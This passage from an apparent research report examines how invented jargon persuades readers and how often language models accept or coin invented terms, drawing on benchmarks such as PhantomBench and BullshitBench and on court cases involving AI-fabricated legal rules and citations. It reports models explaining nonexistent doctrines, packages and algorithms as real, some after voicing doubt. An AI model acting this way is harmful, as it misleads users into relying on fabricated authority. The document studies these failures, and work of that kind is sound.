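Names are one kind of expert-sounding language. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) studied another kind by adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. Some participants read a bad explanation that merely restated the finding, while others read the same explanation with an added remark that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. Such additions made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. They did not do so for 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

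*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found broadly the same thing online. Among 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly for those with less expertise. In the classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students over 15 years each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. But here, adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely raised the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. The classroom experiment used only one example, and its results varied a lot from year to year. The effect on laypeople appears to be real but mild, according to a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that the paper cites.

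Whether jargon helps seems to depend on how complete the explanation is. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) compared circular explanations with complete ones that described each step from cause to effect. Adding jargon to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale. Adding it to a complete explanation had no detectable effect on satisfaction and made the text harder to understand.

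Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. In a later experiment, participants rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon. Invented words such as "dryholysis", a variant of the chemical term "hydrolysis", also made circular explanations more satisfying, including in mock social media posts. Once the researchers controlled for perceived gaps, the invented words had no clear effect of their own.

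These experiments also test borrowed authority better than the Depathapy questions do. Jargon made the source seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it increased satisfaction only with circular ones, so apparent expertise alone cannot explain the increase. This suggests that an invented principle should add most to AI advice when the reasoning is weakest. "Reversion nullius" could make the two-sentence answer about the field much more convincing, but it would add little to an answer that went through the deed and the local law on dissolved clubs.

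The illusion weakens when people have to explain the phenomenon themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo asked 512 participants to explain each phenomenon in their own words and then rate the original explanation again. Satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points if they contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if they did not. A follow-up question about the missing content also reduced the advantage of jargon. Someone who tried to explain to a cousin why the field had come back might likewise notice that only the doctrine's name had made the explanation convincing.

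Real terms can also hide a circular explanation. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, had students in Chile and Russia rate three kinds of answer to questions such as why alcohol promotes cancer. One answer was that alcohol is a substance that promotes cancer, another that it is a carcinogen, and a third that its by-products damage DNA. The first two mean the same thing, but students rated the answer with the label about 0.9 points higher than the first in Chile and 1.9 points higher in Russia. They rated the proper explanation higher still, by 1.4 and 1.0 points. So people prefer real reasons to labels when they can compare them, but someone reading a single chatbot answer usually can't. Knowing the label's definition made no clear difference, although the samples were too small to detect a modest one.

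### The case for trusting names

It can still be reasonable to trust a named principle, because most names that people meet in medicine or law refer to something, and nobody can investigate every one. *Metacognition and abstract concepts* gives the example of a person who can't tell an elm from a beech but learns that deer live in beech woods. The word "beech" is enough for that person to ask a friend which trees to look for. Sloman, Patterson and Barbey (2021), in *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge*, argue that much of what people know works this way. Someone who has forgotten what zirconium is can still say truthfully that it comes after yttrium in the periodic table, because chemists have fixed the meaning of the words.

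A real doctrine's name works in the same way. A tenant who learns the name of a rule can search for it, ask a lawyer about it and recognize it in a letter from the landlord. The name also lets people who disagree discuss the same thing, and the Russian experiment suggests that it may help them remember the details. Even an unfamiliar name can tell people something about what it refers to. *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical* points out that someone who has never heard the word "decagonal" can often work out that a decagonal house has ten sides.

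The same habits fail when no community uses the name. "Reversion nullius" may mislead a reader who is good at interpreting legal names more easily than one who finds the phrase meaningless. Sloman and colleagues note that people sometimes claim to know about concepts that researchers have made up, so language models are not alone in accepting false names. They also list a reliable way to tell good sources from bad as one condition for passing on knowledge successfully. For most of history, a name could sound established only after many people had adopted it, but a language model can produce one that sounds just as established in a single sentence.

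### From these experiments to AI advice

None of the experiments in this section showed people an invented principle in a chatbot's advice. The closest evidence about AI answers is the slight preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but the people in those comparisons were choosing between answers, not deciding whether to act on one.

The hidden-cause account may also not carry over well from medicine to law or religion. A syndrome is supposed to cause its symptoms, but a legal doctrine justifies a result without causing it in that sense. Giffin and colleagues doubt that their effect would extend to categories that people don't think of as causes, such as mathematical concepts. Entrenchment seems more relevant in law and religion, where a doctrine has force because courts use it and a maxim has force because a community accepts it.

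Finding an answer satisfying also doesn't mean acting on it. A person may still call a solicitor before fencing the field. Cruz and Lombrozo acknowledge that they measured judgments of explanations, not decisions, and that more skeptical readers might not assume the jargon is legitimate. Whether people are more skeptical of a chatbot than of a printed story probably depends on the person and the subject.

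Cruz and Lombrozo discuss language models only as a possible implication of their work. They worry that jargon in AI answers could lead people to stop looking for information too early. In several of their experiments, though, jargon also made people more likely to want an expert's advice before deciding whether an explanation was true. Chatbot users may turn to the chatbot itself as the most convenient expert and ask it to explain reversion nullius. They could then end up consulting no other source, just as if they had stopped looking.

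## How often models treat invented terms as real

Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench tests models with questions about invented names, such as what "reversion nullius" means. Of its 62,411 invented names, 36,901 are terms, mostly medical, and 25,510 are names of particular events, works and places, such as "Octave of Florian" for a holiday.

### How PhantomBench makes a term

A program builds each term from a list of real ones. One of Jung and Gonen's examples starts with "nuclear chemistry":

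1. The program splits words from the list at common prefixes and suffixes. "Enteric" yields "enter", and "macromolecule" yields "molecule".
2. It joins the start of one word to the end of another, which produces "entermolecule".
3. It replaces half the words of a real term with blended words or with real words from elsewhere in the list. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".
4. It searches for the new term in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discards the term if the exact phrase appears even once.

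Both words in "reversion nullius" are real, so the term required no blending. The program presumably replaced one word of a two-word legal term.

The search eliminated 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen then thinned out names that repeated the same pattern, which left 62,411. Dolma ends in 2023, so the search could have missed newer terms. A model with Google search checked a sample of 2,260 names and judged 4.6% to be real, but removing these barely changed the results. Two fluent English speakers rated the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones, although their ratings agreed little more than chance would predict.

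Jung and Gonen put questions about these names to 23 models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was an abstention. On 120 answers that four people also labeled, it matched the human labels at least as well as the people matched one another. The hallucination rate (HR) is then:

> HR = (1/N) × Σ 1[Abstain(rᵢ) = False]

N is the number of answers and rᵢ is one of them. The bracket counts 1 if the answer is not an abstention and 0 if it is, so the rate is the share of answers in which the model did not abstain. For example, when Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B what the 725 invented legal terms meant, it explained 636, a rate of 87.7%. The averages for the whole test weight its 17 categories equally, so 300 invented natural disasters count as much as 28,347 medical terms from the largest source.

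### The wording of the question

Six small open models answered questions about every name in the test. They accepted 16.2% of the names when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. For the legal terms alone, the averages were about 21% and 41%.

The gap is wider in some newer models. These are the rates for several models on a sample of 1,060 invented terms, nearly all medical or scientific:

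| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

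Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% of the terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 41.6% of them when asked what they meant. So for at least 35% of the terms, it denied or doubted the term when asked about it directly but still explained its meaning on request. The model had some ability to tell that these terms were suspect but did not use it when asked for their meaning.

Jung and Gonen conclude that models invent more when a question presupposes that the term exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because "When did X originate?" also presupposes it, and Llama 3.1 8B almost never gave a date. A model can guess the meaning of "urodynamic carotid stenosis" from its parts, but not the year it originated. Jung and Gonen similarly suggest that questions about meaning allow a wider range of plausible answers. Models also did worse on questions about a term's etymology, uses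 and relation to other terms than on questions about dates and places.

The scoring may also make the figures for dates and places too low. Jung and Gonen's categories of abstention include answers that decline to give a detail but still treat the term as real. A reply that reversion nullius "has no single date of origin" could count as an abstention, even though the user would come away believing the doctrine exists.

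Programming requests can also name software that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 270 requests that no honest answer could fulfil. Some named invented software or algorithms, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The models hallucinated, meaning they wrote code based on something false or nonexistent, 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the remaining answers were sensible, such as correcting a misspelled name. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

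Each request came in one of ten framings. The rate was 64% for requests that began "For our internal docs, write a short example", 56% for "My tech lead asked me to", and 43% for "I'm learning" followed by the name of a programming language. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models examine a request less closely when it sounds like routine, approved work. The gap between the 64% and 43% rates could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 34 points, and some of it may come from differences between the requests, since each appeared in only one framing.

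Someone who has been told about a doctrine is unlikely to ask whether it exists. The user with the field would more likely ask what reversion nullius means, or how to rely on it in a letter to the neighbors. The rates for questions that assume a term is real are therefore a better guide to ordinary use than the rates for questions about whether it exists.

### Plausible names

Dasu and colleagues also found that hallucination rates varied greatly with whether a false name looked right. In requests involving npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, the models wrote code for nonexistent packages 94% of the time, but misspelled names of real packages led to hallucinations only 14% of the time.

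One invented package was "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly for loading a program's settings. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate overall, described another invented package as a library from Microsoft. That detail gives the reader less reason to check, much as the phrase "the settled doctrine of" does in legal advice. An attacker can also register an invented name and fill the package with harmful code.

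The gap between 94% and 14% probably overstates the effect of plausibility. A model received full credit if it silently corrected a typo and used the real package, whether or not it had noticed anything wrong, but it could not make such a correction for a package that had never existed. The npm figure is also based on only 12 requests, and rates for other kinds of invented software were lower, down to 33% for Java.

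Some of the study's invented algorithms have surnames attached, which makes them closer to legal doctrines. All 17 models treated the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", a supposed way to index text using almost no memory, as real. gpt-oss 120B described it in the style of a research paper and credited it to a mix of real and invented authors.

PhantomBench measures plausibility more directly. Jung and Gonen compared how often seven models accepted each name with how natural the name looked. Models accepted a name slightly more often if a language model gave it a higher probability (a correlation of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match) or if it closely resembled the real name it came from (0.21). Both correlations are weak, but every name was generated to look plausible, so the test contains few obviously absurd names that might have made the effect clearer.

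Another study used invented bacteria. Real species have two-part Latin names such as *Escherichia coli*, with the genus first. On their project website, Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, describe four recipes, each of which produced 50 names:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
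- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) reports how 57 models responded to these 200 names. The models had to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if the species was not real or they had no information about it. They gave one of the three knowledge ratings in 33.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model. These totals combine all four recipes, so they don't show whether the more realistic names received these ratings more often.

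The best scores may also overstate how careful models would be in conversation. The question included a warning that the species might not be real and an answer to use in that case, so it was closer to asking whether the species existed than to asking for an explanation. However, even a claim of "limited" knowledge counted as a hallucination. According to the project website, the leading models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of fewer than 1% of the invented species, while the weakest did so for about 65%.

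### BullshitBench and its critics

*BullshitBench v2*, which Peter Gostev publishes on GitHub as petergpt, contains 100 nonsense questions written in mostly real vocabulary: 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, including plausible nonexistent frameworks, real mechanisms applied where they don't belong, and nonsense nested inside other nonsense. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every answer, giving 2 points for clear pushback, 1 for a partial challenge and 0 for accepting the nonsense.

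Arena, a platform that compares AI models, has published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of answers with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude models took the top 11 places, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best results from other developers were 78% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 67% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20, and 48% each for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%.

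In May 2026, petergpt added scores for the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. The benchmark's online viewer breaks results down by field and technique, but Arena's figures are overall totals, so they do not show how often models accepted the nonexistent frameworks, the closest match to invented principles.

In the self-published *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, Ashita Orbis argues that the benchmark's scoring confuses noticing nonsense with refusing to engage with it. One question asked about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of parts of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was "not a standard legal term", then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the answer zero, the same score as an answer that never questioned the term.

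Estimates of how often models treat invented terms as real depend on what counts as noticing that a term is invented. Orbis searched 3,242 failed answers for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or about 6%. A broader search that included words such as "metaphor" raised the figure to roughly 25%, but those words appeared more often in failed answers than in successful ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had noticed the problem. Giving the 6% partial credit would have raised each developer's average by no more than 0.06 on the two-point scale and would hardly have affected the ranking.

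The scoring is also defensible. Orbis accepts that safety depends on what the user takes away, and the Gemini user takes away a method for measuring something that does not exist. The disclaimer that the term was not standard meets one condition for harmless coinage, but the coinage was not harmless because the advice was still built on the term.

Different tests could score that answer differently. BullshitBench gave it zero. Dasu and colleagues would probably also count it as a failure, because they treat a warning followed by the requested code as a hallucination. About a fifth of the hallucinations in their study were of this kind. PhantomBench might count it as an abstention, since Jung and Gonen accept a guess about a term's meaning if the model expresses enough doubt. So a 40% rate on one test is not directly comparable with 40% on another.

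The judges are another source of uncertainty. Orbis found that at least one of the three disagreed with the others on 30% of answers. On average, GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other judges did, so self-preference does not explain why Claude models lead.

### Newer and larger models

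Anthropic's models have improved quickly on BullshitBench. Arena reports clear pushback rates of 43% for Claude Opus 4.1, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's rate rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, while Google's rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arena suggests that the ability to push back depends on how a developer trains a model and does not simply come with greater capability.

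Newer models may not be better at recognizing invented terms. PhantomBench found that, on questions about the meaning of terms, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted more invented terms than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted even more.

None of these tests includes the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newest model in PhantomBench is Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the six models that answered the full set are small ones from 2025 or earlier. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, and every model in the bacteria study dates from 2023 to 2025. Today's best models may do much better than these averages, though possibly not all of them, given how differently Google's and Anthropic's models have developed.

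Size has no consistent effect either. In the Qwen 3 family, Jung and Gonen found that acceptance mostly fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It then rose again at 32 billion, from 16% to 43% on questions about where an invented event or work was located. On questions about the meaning of invented terms, Llama's rate rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters to 51% at 70 billion, although the two models also came from different releases.

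Dasu and colleagues offer a possible reason for the mixed results. Larger models were better at recognizing that a task was impossible in theory, such as writing a program that breaks a known mathematical limit. Hallucination rates on these requests fell from 84% among models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% among those of 80 billion or more. For invented packages and other software features, rates fell only from 88% to 61%, and the trend was not statistically significant. The smaller models ran in a compressed form, which may have worsened their results.

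A model can work out that a task is impossible by applying a principle it has learned, but it can't deduce that nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite", because nothing about the name rules it out. Invented legal doctrines are probably also hard to rule out by reasoning. A lawyer might notice that reversion nullius conflicts with other rules of property law, but many invented doctrines would fit into a legal system without contradiction.

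### Models that reason before answering

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply still often treat invented terms as real. In PhantomBench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 32B accepted 9% of terms when asked whether they existed, but 67% when asked what they meant. For OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, set to reason briefly, the rates were 4% and 55%.

With more reasoning, gpt-oss 20B seemed to improve, and its rate on meaning questions fell to 41%. However, it often ran out of space before finishing. It completed 80% of its answers about meaning and only 25% of those about a term's origin. Jung and Gonen calculated the rates from completed answers, so the improvement may partly depend on which questions the model finished.

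On BullshitBench, Arena found that extra reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at rejecting nonsense. It tentatively suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. When Orbis compared 25 models with and without extra reasoning, eight improved with it, 11 got worse and six barely changed.

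Orbis attributes part of the decline to length. When reasoning made answers longer, scores tended to fall, because the judges' instructions penalize answers in which helpful content outweighs the objection. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its answer to one legal question with a flat rejection and scored 2. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent", used psychology to answer it, and scored 0. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the longer answer, but that answer would have left a user more confident in the nonsense, so the low score seems fair.

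In the programming study, MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 31% of requests that named nonexistent software, far less often than the other large models. But it reached its output limit before answering 28 of 361 requests, including some that could have been fulfilled. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit eightfold, it finished 23 of the 28.

### Specialist models and rare terms

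One might expect a model with extra legal or medical training to know which terms its field uses. Jung and Gonen compared three specialist models with the general models they came from, or close equivalents, and averaged the results over questions about existence, meaning, date and place:

| Field of the invented terms | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |
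| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |

SaulLM accepted nearly nine out of ten invented legal terms, far more than its general counterpart, but MedGemma accepted about half as many invented medical terms as its general counterpart. Jung and Gonen did not test why the results differ. Training on more legal text may have made SaulLM better at interpreting legal-sounding phrases without teaching it which terms are real, and MedGemma's developers may have trained it differently. The comparison covered only three pairs of small models, so the safest conclusion is that a specialist label does not make a model more reliable at rejecting invented terms.

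Tests with invented terms may also indicate how models handle real but obscure ones. Jung and Gonen collected rare names, with at most 15 matches in the Dolma text corpus, and common names, with at least 500. They compared how often eight models abstained on each kind of name, for every type of question. Abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare names, but only 0.306 with those on common names.

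Models also abstained in similar ways, expressing doubt, asking for context or suggesting a different term in roughly the same proportions for invented and rare names. Jung and Gonen therefore propose using invented terms in place of rare ones, which are harder to test because somebody has to establish the right answer. None of their real legal terms was rare enough to include, so the comparison covers medicine, science and the names of events, works and places, but not law.

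A model can have a low hallucination rate because it distinguishes real names from invented ones or because it often declines to answer. Several of the most cautious models in PhantomBench, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained relatively often on common real terms. If a model treats rare and invented terms alike, its doubt about reversion nullius is little help to the user, because it might express the same doubt about a real but obscure doctrine.

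Dasu and colleagues tested whether models were refusing requests indiscriminately by giving them 91 programming requests that closely resembled the impossible ones but could be fulfilled. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts. In programming, at least, the models that refused most false requests were not refusing everything.

### When nobody supplies the name

Every question in PhantomBench and the bacteria study contains a false name, and every question in BullshitBench contains a false premise. All three test whether a model accepts the falsehood it is given, not whether it invents names unprompted, so a model that rejects every false name might still invent one.

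The possible requests in the programming study provide rare evidence of models inventing terms themselves, because each request had a real solution. The models hallucinated in about 5% of these answers, and in roughly three quarters of those cases the code tried to install, import or call something that does not exist. For instance, MiniMax-M3 invented a method called "delayedRun" and presented it as part of Java's standard library.

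Across the 17 models, this rate tended to be higher in those that accepted more false requests, with a correlation of 0.64. Dasu and colleagues take this as a sign of a general tendency to fabricate. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were clear exceptions. MiniMax-M3 was the best model at rejecting impossible requests, hallucinating on 23% of them, but it hallucinated on 9% of the possible ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated on 53% of the impossible requests and none of the possible ones.

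Code also differs from advice in ways that affect the count. A program needs exact names for its packages and methods, so a model has to supply some, while the answer about the field could have left the doctrine out. An invented method usually fails when somebody runs the code, but an invented doctrine can go unnoticed for years. The 5% figure shows that models coin names unprompted, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in legal, medical or religious advice.

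## Invented doctrines, tests and provisions in law

A legal doctrine is a general rule that courts have built up over many decisions. Under the clean hands doctrine, for example, a court may refuse some remedies to a person who has acted in bad faith in the same matter. A legal test is a set of questions or conditions that a court uses to decide whether a rule applies. A provision is a single piece of written law, usually numbered, such as an article of a code or a paragraph of a court's procedural rules.

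Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a completely fabricated case as the easiest kind of legal hallucination to catch. An invented provision can be just as easy to catch if its number is out of range. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents that do legal work, gives the example of "Article 1300" in a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. A false description of a real article takes more work to catch, because the reader has to compare it with the text of the code.

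A doctrine has no number to check, and a failed search for its name does not prove it was invented. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that when an answer cites a real source, that source must support the claim for the right jurisdiction and date.

### Charlotin's database

The usual source for counting AI errors in court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

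The list held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a legal data company, found 2,184 on the site in October 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 on 23 November.

New cases may be slowing down. Robert's article gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but part of the fall could come from delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for earlier years if the figures go by decision date. In that case, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions after the end of 2025, when the database held only about 712. The counts for recent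 quarters may grow in the same way.

Most entries describe each error with two labels. One gives the type of error ("Fabricated", "False Quotes", "Misrepresented" or "Outdated Advice"). The other gives the material affected, such as "Case Law", "Doctrinal Work" or "Legal Norm". The entries under "Legal Norm" are the most relevant to invented principles.

*Small Moves Canada v. Garner*, from November 2025, is an example of "Fabricated: Legal Norm". According to Charlotin, a British Columbia tribunal found that the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" did not exist and refused to consider the fraud claims that relied on it. "Misrepresented: Legal Norm" covers real rules misstated in a filing. In a California case from the same month, a lawyer misquoted a real section of the state's Civil Code and cited nonexistent cases alongside it.

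Legal norms make up a small part of Charlotin's database. Among 50 consecutive entries for 4 to 17 November 2025, six involve a legal norm, and three of those are labelled "Fabricated". Among 50 entries for 9 to 23 January 2026, only one does, a misrepresented norm in a prosecutor's filing. These two runs are too short to establish the share for the whole database, but they are consistent with Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), in which fabricated citations were the most common type among more than 400 incidents.

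The three November entries do not describe the fabricated norms, which could be statutes, court rules or doctrines. The entries are *Wills v Wilson* and *Clarke v State of Queensland*, both from Australia, and *McNae v. ARAG Insurance Company*, from Washington State. All three involve people who represented themselves.

None of these figures shows how often errors occur because, as UNC Law Library notes, the public learns of an error only if somebody catches it and the court reports it. Vaquill's analysis adds that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

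The database probably misses more invented rules than invented cases. An opposing lawyer who looks up a citation and finds nothing has strong evidence of fabrication within a minute. But a false statement of law looks much like a weak argument, which courts routinely reject without asking whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### False rules in court filings

One of the clearest examples of a false rule comes from *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a case in a federal appeals court in the American South. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief written largely or wholly by AI, in which the court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact.

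The lawyer's client said that an identity thief had taken out a car loan in his name. The brief cited a real case, *United States v. Miller*, for the rule that "government-issued fraud documentation triggers evidentiary presumption". An evidentiary presumption allows a court to treat something as proved unless the other side disproves it, so such a rule could help a victim of identity theft. The judges could not find this rule in *Miller*, but they did not decide whether any other court recognizes it. The ruling therefore shows that the attribution was false, but only suggests that the rule was invented.

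Elrod observed that AI errors now often take this form, with false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases.

False rules can also survive a correction. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a July 2026 Delaware case, the court found "fictitious citations, fabricated quotations, and hallucinated legal propositions" in a brief. According to Delaware Litigation, a blog by a practicing lawyer, the corrected version removed quotation marks but kept some of the false statements of law. The lawyer who filed it insisted that the propositions were accurate. The court ordered him and his firm to explain under oath how they had used AI. The blog does not list the propositions, so some may have been misstatements of real rules rather than invented ones.

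A federal court in Oregon had dealt with similar behavior in December 2025, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill's summary of the order, the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a coverup. The deletions made the brief harder to check because the remaining statements no longer had citations a reader could look up.

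### The Quebec award

In Quebec, an arbitrator cited invented authorities in his own decision. A company that provided accommodation for adults had claimed unpaid fees from a public health body, and in August 2025 he dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement had come too late. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that his analysis relied solely on three nonexistent court cases, a nonexistent arbitral award, a fake academic article and a real labor tribunal decision that did not support his point.

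The Superior Court of Quebec annulled the award in 2026. It reasoned that the parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his own reasons, which he could not leave to AI. An arbitrator may use AI to help with drafting, and a few false citations on a side issue might not be enough to annul an award. But Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* points out that the false citations in this award were central to the legal analysis.

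However, the arbitrator applied a real rule. The parties' agreement set a 90-day limit for the notice, and the court found that limit valid. This is therefore a case of false authority for a real rule, the reverse of what happened with the presumption in *Fletcher*. A lawyer who checked only whether the limit was lawful would have found nothing wrong with the award.

### Tests of chatbots and legal research tools

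In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues measured legal hallucination more systematically than courts can. They asked four chatbots about randomly chosen American federal cases, with questions ranging from whether a case was real to what the court had held. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on well-known cases and often accepted false legal assumptions in the questions. The figures are mainly of historical interest, because the models are now several generations old and most of the questions concerned real cases.

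In *Hallucination-Free?*, some of the same researchers then tested products sold to lawyers, putting 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three search a legal database before answering. The researchers registered their questions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

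By that standard, Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about a third of its answers, and each of the other two in more than one in six. Lexis+ AI was both correct and properly sourced 65% of the time. Westlaw's higher rate may partly reflect length, since its answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. A newer study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), deals with this by counting false claims as well as answers that contain one. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technique these tools use.)

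Some of the errors were invented or distorted rules. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as stating that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late filing. The claim about deadlines is probably also wrong, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional. A creditor who believed the tool might abandon a late complaint that a court could still hear.

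Lexis+ AI described the equity clean-up doctrine as closing the court to people who have acted in bad faith, which is the clean hands doctrine. The clean-up doctrine lets a court that is already hearing a claim for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related claims for money. A quick check would have found nothing wrong, because the names are similar, both doctrines are real, and the answer cited a real case.

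Searching a database did not always keep the tools from accepting invented names either. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. An empty search result can indicate that a name is made up, but this search presumably matched "Luther" in the case name, and the tool treated the result as an answer. A search for reversion nullius could similarly return real cases about reversions.

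The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, and the products have probably changed since. But the examples show that a tool can invent a provision even when it has access to the correct law.

### Laws and precedents that models cite unasked

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) measures what models cite when nobody gives them a false name. It uses 21 written questions from 2021 to 2023. Each question describes a long set of facts and asks for a legal argument, so a good answer has to name the relevant law. Three models answered every question in three settings: with the question alone, with sample answers from earlier exams, and with both the samples and the text of relevant articles.

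A law school graduate then checked every law and precedent in the 189 answers. Of the 2,575 mentions of laws, 381 were wrong (14.8%), compared with 295 of the 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%). One likely reason for the gap is that many texts repeat a code's limited number of articles, while far fewer mention a typical precedent. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts more errors for such rarely repeated facts.

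The totals also hide large differences between the models. These figures combine the three settings:

| Model | Laws and precedents mentioned | Wrong | Share wrong | Average exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 408 | 45 | 11.0% | 16.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 801 | 92 | 11.5% | 29.9 |
| o3 | 1,807 | 539 | 29.8% | 29.9 |

OpenAI's o3 produced four fifths of all the errors, between eight and nine per answer. Claude 3 Opus made about one sixth as many errors and received the same average score from legal experts. So o3's additional citations did not earn it a higher average score, although they may have made its answers look better supported. Giving the models the relevant articles lowered the error rate for all three, most clearly for Claude 3 Opus, whose rate fell from 17.6% with sample answers alone to 5.1%.

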